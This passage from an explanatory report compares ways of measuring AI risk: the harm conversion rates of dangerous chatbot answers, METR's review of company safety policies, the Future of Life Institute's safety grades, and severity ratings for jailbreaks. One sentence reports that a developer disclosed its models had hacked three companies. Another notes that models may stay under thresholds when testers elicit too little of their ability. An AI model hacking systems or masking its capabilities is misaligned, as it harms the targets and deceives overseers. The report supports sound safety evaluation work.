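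For a general-purpose model, the biggest uncertainty is how often a dangerous answer leads to harm. Suppose a developer expects its chatbot to give 100 dangerous answers in a year. If one in 1,000 leads to a harmful event, the expected number of events is 0.1. If one in ten does, it is 10. More testing of the chatbot can't resolve this hundredfold difference, because the rate depends on who reads the answers and what they do next. Trials with volunteers help a little, but volunteers who follow instructions in a supervised laboratory aren't much like criminals.

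The 4,000 wrongful rejections don't make the hiring classifier riskier than this chatbot, since one harmful event may be far worse than one rejection. How much worse is a value judgement, but some simple arithmetic shows when the unknown conversion rate matters:

4,000 rejections ÷ 10 events = 400 rejections per event

4,000 rejections ÷ 0.1 events = 40,000 rejections per event

At either conversion rate, people who think a harmful event is worse than 40,000 wrongful rejections will rank the chatbot as the greater risk, and people who think it is less bad than 400 will rank the hiring classifier higher. Only people whose views fall between those two figures need a better estimate of the conversion rate to decide.

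For most release decisions, comparing a hiring tool with a chatbot isn't much use, because nobody has to choose between them. Employers need to know whether a hiring tool is fairer than their recruiters, and car makers need to know whether their software misses fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Both sides of each of these comparisons have the same unit.

### METR's comparison and the company grades

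Several organisations have tried to make developers easier to compare. METR checked the December 2025 versions of twelve company policies for nine elements. All twelve covered deployment safeguards, accountability and how the company would update the policy. Nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven covered eliciting the model's full capabilities during tests.

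A comparison like this can expose weaknesses that are easy to miss in a single document. METR notes that xAI and Magic, a company that develops coding models, rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most of the others, but neither is among the seven companies that cover full elicitation. Without it, a model can stay below a numerical threshold simply because the testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. According to METR's list of threats, only two of the twelve companies, Cohere and NVIDIA, cover unlawful discrimination.

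However, METR recorded only whether a policy contained an element, not how strong the element was or whether the company kept to it. The comparison is also partly out of date, because Anthropic and Google have both replaced the versions METR used. METR counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by July 2026 all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

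The index gives companies grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, a panel of seven independent experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The risk assessment domain has six indicators:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- how openly the company describes its elicitation methods
- trials of how much a model helps people to do harm
- independent review of the company's evaluations
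- testing by outsiders before release
- bug bounties

In this domain, the panel judged what companies had done for their current flagship models, and gave no credit for promises. The results were:

| Company | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D− | F |
| Z.ai | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− |
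| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers, although the top three companies received the same letter grade. OpenAI's lead over the other two is too small to mean much, but the gap between the top three and the rest probably reflects a real difference in how well they assess risk.

The reviewers graded against fixed standards, so in principle every company could have got an A. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and not all of them graded every domain. The Future of Life Institute then averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. This method lets experts use their judgement, but readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. For example, four Cs would produce the same average as two As and two Fs.

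Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published, supplemented by a survey that five of the nine answered. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. An F may therefore mean that a company tests very little or that it publishes very little. The Institute explained Chinese regulation to reviewers so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American and European disclosure habits, but this can't replace missing test results.

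The grades are also based only on evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect Anthropic's later disclosures that its models had hacked three companies and that its classifiers had been switched off for contractors.

More importantly, the index grades how well a developer assesses risk rather than how dangerous the model is. A company with a weak model and no tests deserves an F for risk assessment, but its model may be much safer than a powerful one whose developer got a C+. The indicators also wouldn't work for other kinds of system. The maker of a hiring classifier would lose marks for not running trials of whether its system helps people do dangerous things, and would get no credit in this domain for checking whether it rejects women more often than men.

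### Rating jailbreaks

A narrower measure may be easier to agree on. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often jailbreaks get past the safeguards of 54 models on a common benchmark, but that percentage doesn't measure how much harm would follow.

The Frontier Model Forum proposed a severity rating for individual jailbreaks in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists the rating's three dimensions: how much capability the attacker gains, the jailbreak's scope, and how easy it is to deploy. The rating is based on CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10 by combining how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the flaw allows. In summer 2026, Anthropic had published an early draft of a framework that it worked on with outside partners.

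When a rating combines scores on several dimensions, the rule for combining them can change the order of the results. Suppose one jailbreak scores 5 out of 5 for capability gained but only 1 for scope and 1 for ease of deployment, while another scores 2 on all three. Adding the scores makes the first more severe, by 7 to 6, but multiplying them makes the second more severe, by 8 to 5. Publishing the three scores next to the total would let users see which kind of jailbreak they are dealing with.

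### The benefits and costs of standardisation

The main argument for common measures is that they make it harder for a company to relax its standards unnoticed. When Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons, outsiders could compare only the old wording with the new. If the industry had shared a definition, they could have asked why Anthropic was departing from it. Anthropic thinks its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties decided which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those developers' arguments were adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom.

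Developers' security recommendations for model weights are easier to compare when they use the same scale. Google and Anthropic both refer to levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and both recommend roughly level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. For biological weapons, Google recommends slightly more than RAND level 2 for models at its critical level, while Anthropic suggests about level 4 for novel weapons. The recommendations probably differ because the two thresholds concern different attackers. Google's concerns people with low to medium resources, who are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal a well-protected model, while Anthropic's concerns much better-funded teams.

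Two companies at RAND's security level 4 might still protect their models quite differently. Google follows the goals of RAND's levels without adopting the concrete measures in RAND's report, and Anthropic writes only that security should be "roughly in line" with a level.

A numerical score can suggest more precision than the judgements behind it support, especially when it combines several of them. A jailbreak rated 7.4 sounds more precisely measured than one rated "serious", but both ratings may rest on the same guess about how much an attacker would gain. A severity score also doesn't show how likely an attack is. In software security, a separate system called EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to EPSS and to CVSS, which rates severity, for lessons about rating jailbreaks. One lesson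 is to rate severity and likelihood separately, since a severe jailbreak that nobody uses may need less urgent attention than a moderate one that is spreading.

An early standard may also be hard to replace. The Future of Life Institute kept all but two of its index's 37 indicators from the previous edition, because stable indicators let readers follow a company over time. But keeping the same indicators also keeps their gaps. The index's domain for current harms relies heavily on safety benchmarks, and one of its reviewers objected that this was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute plans to broaden that domain in later editions. A law or an insurance contract built on the same indicators would take longer to change.

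A weak standard can also lead developers to stop once they have met it. METR (2025) published a template, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, that any developer can use to write a safety framework. METR warned that it didn't consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Developers in a hurry could still copy it and fill in the blanks.

So far, regulators have mostly standardised the form of thresholds. Developers that follow the EU's Code define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess their thresholds. Neither specifies how much help with a biological weapon a model can provide before it must have stronger safeguards. This avoids writing a bad number into law, but two companies can both comply while accepting very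 different risks.

For now, it seems better to standardise what developers report than to require the same thresholds or a single score. Every assessment of whether a system helps with weapons could state who was helped, with which tasks, against what baseline, and how much effort the testers made. Assessments of a hiring classifier or a perception system could state the unit of failure, the number of cases and the performance of whatever the system replaces. If the developer in the earlier example published all four success rates (2%, 4%, 10% and 12%), readers could choose their own baseline without first having to agree on whether 2021 or 2023 was the right year. Publishing them would take the developer little extra work beyond the trials.
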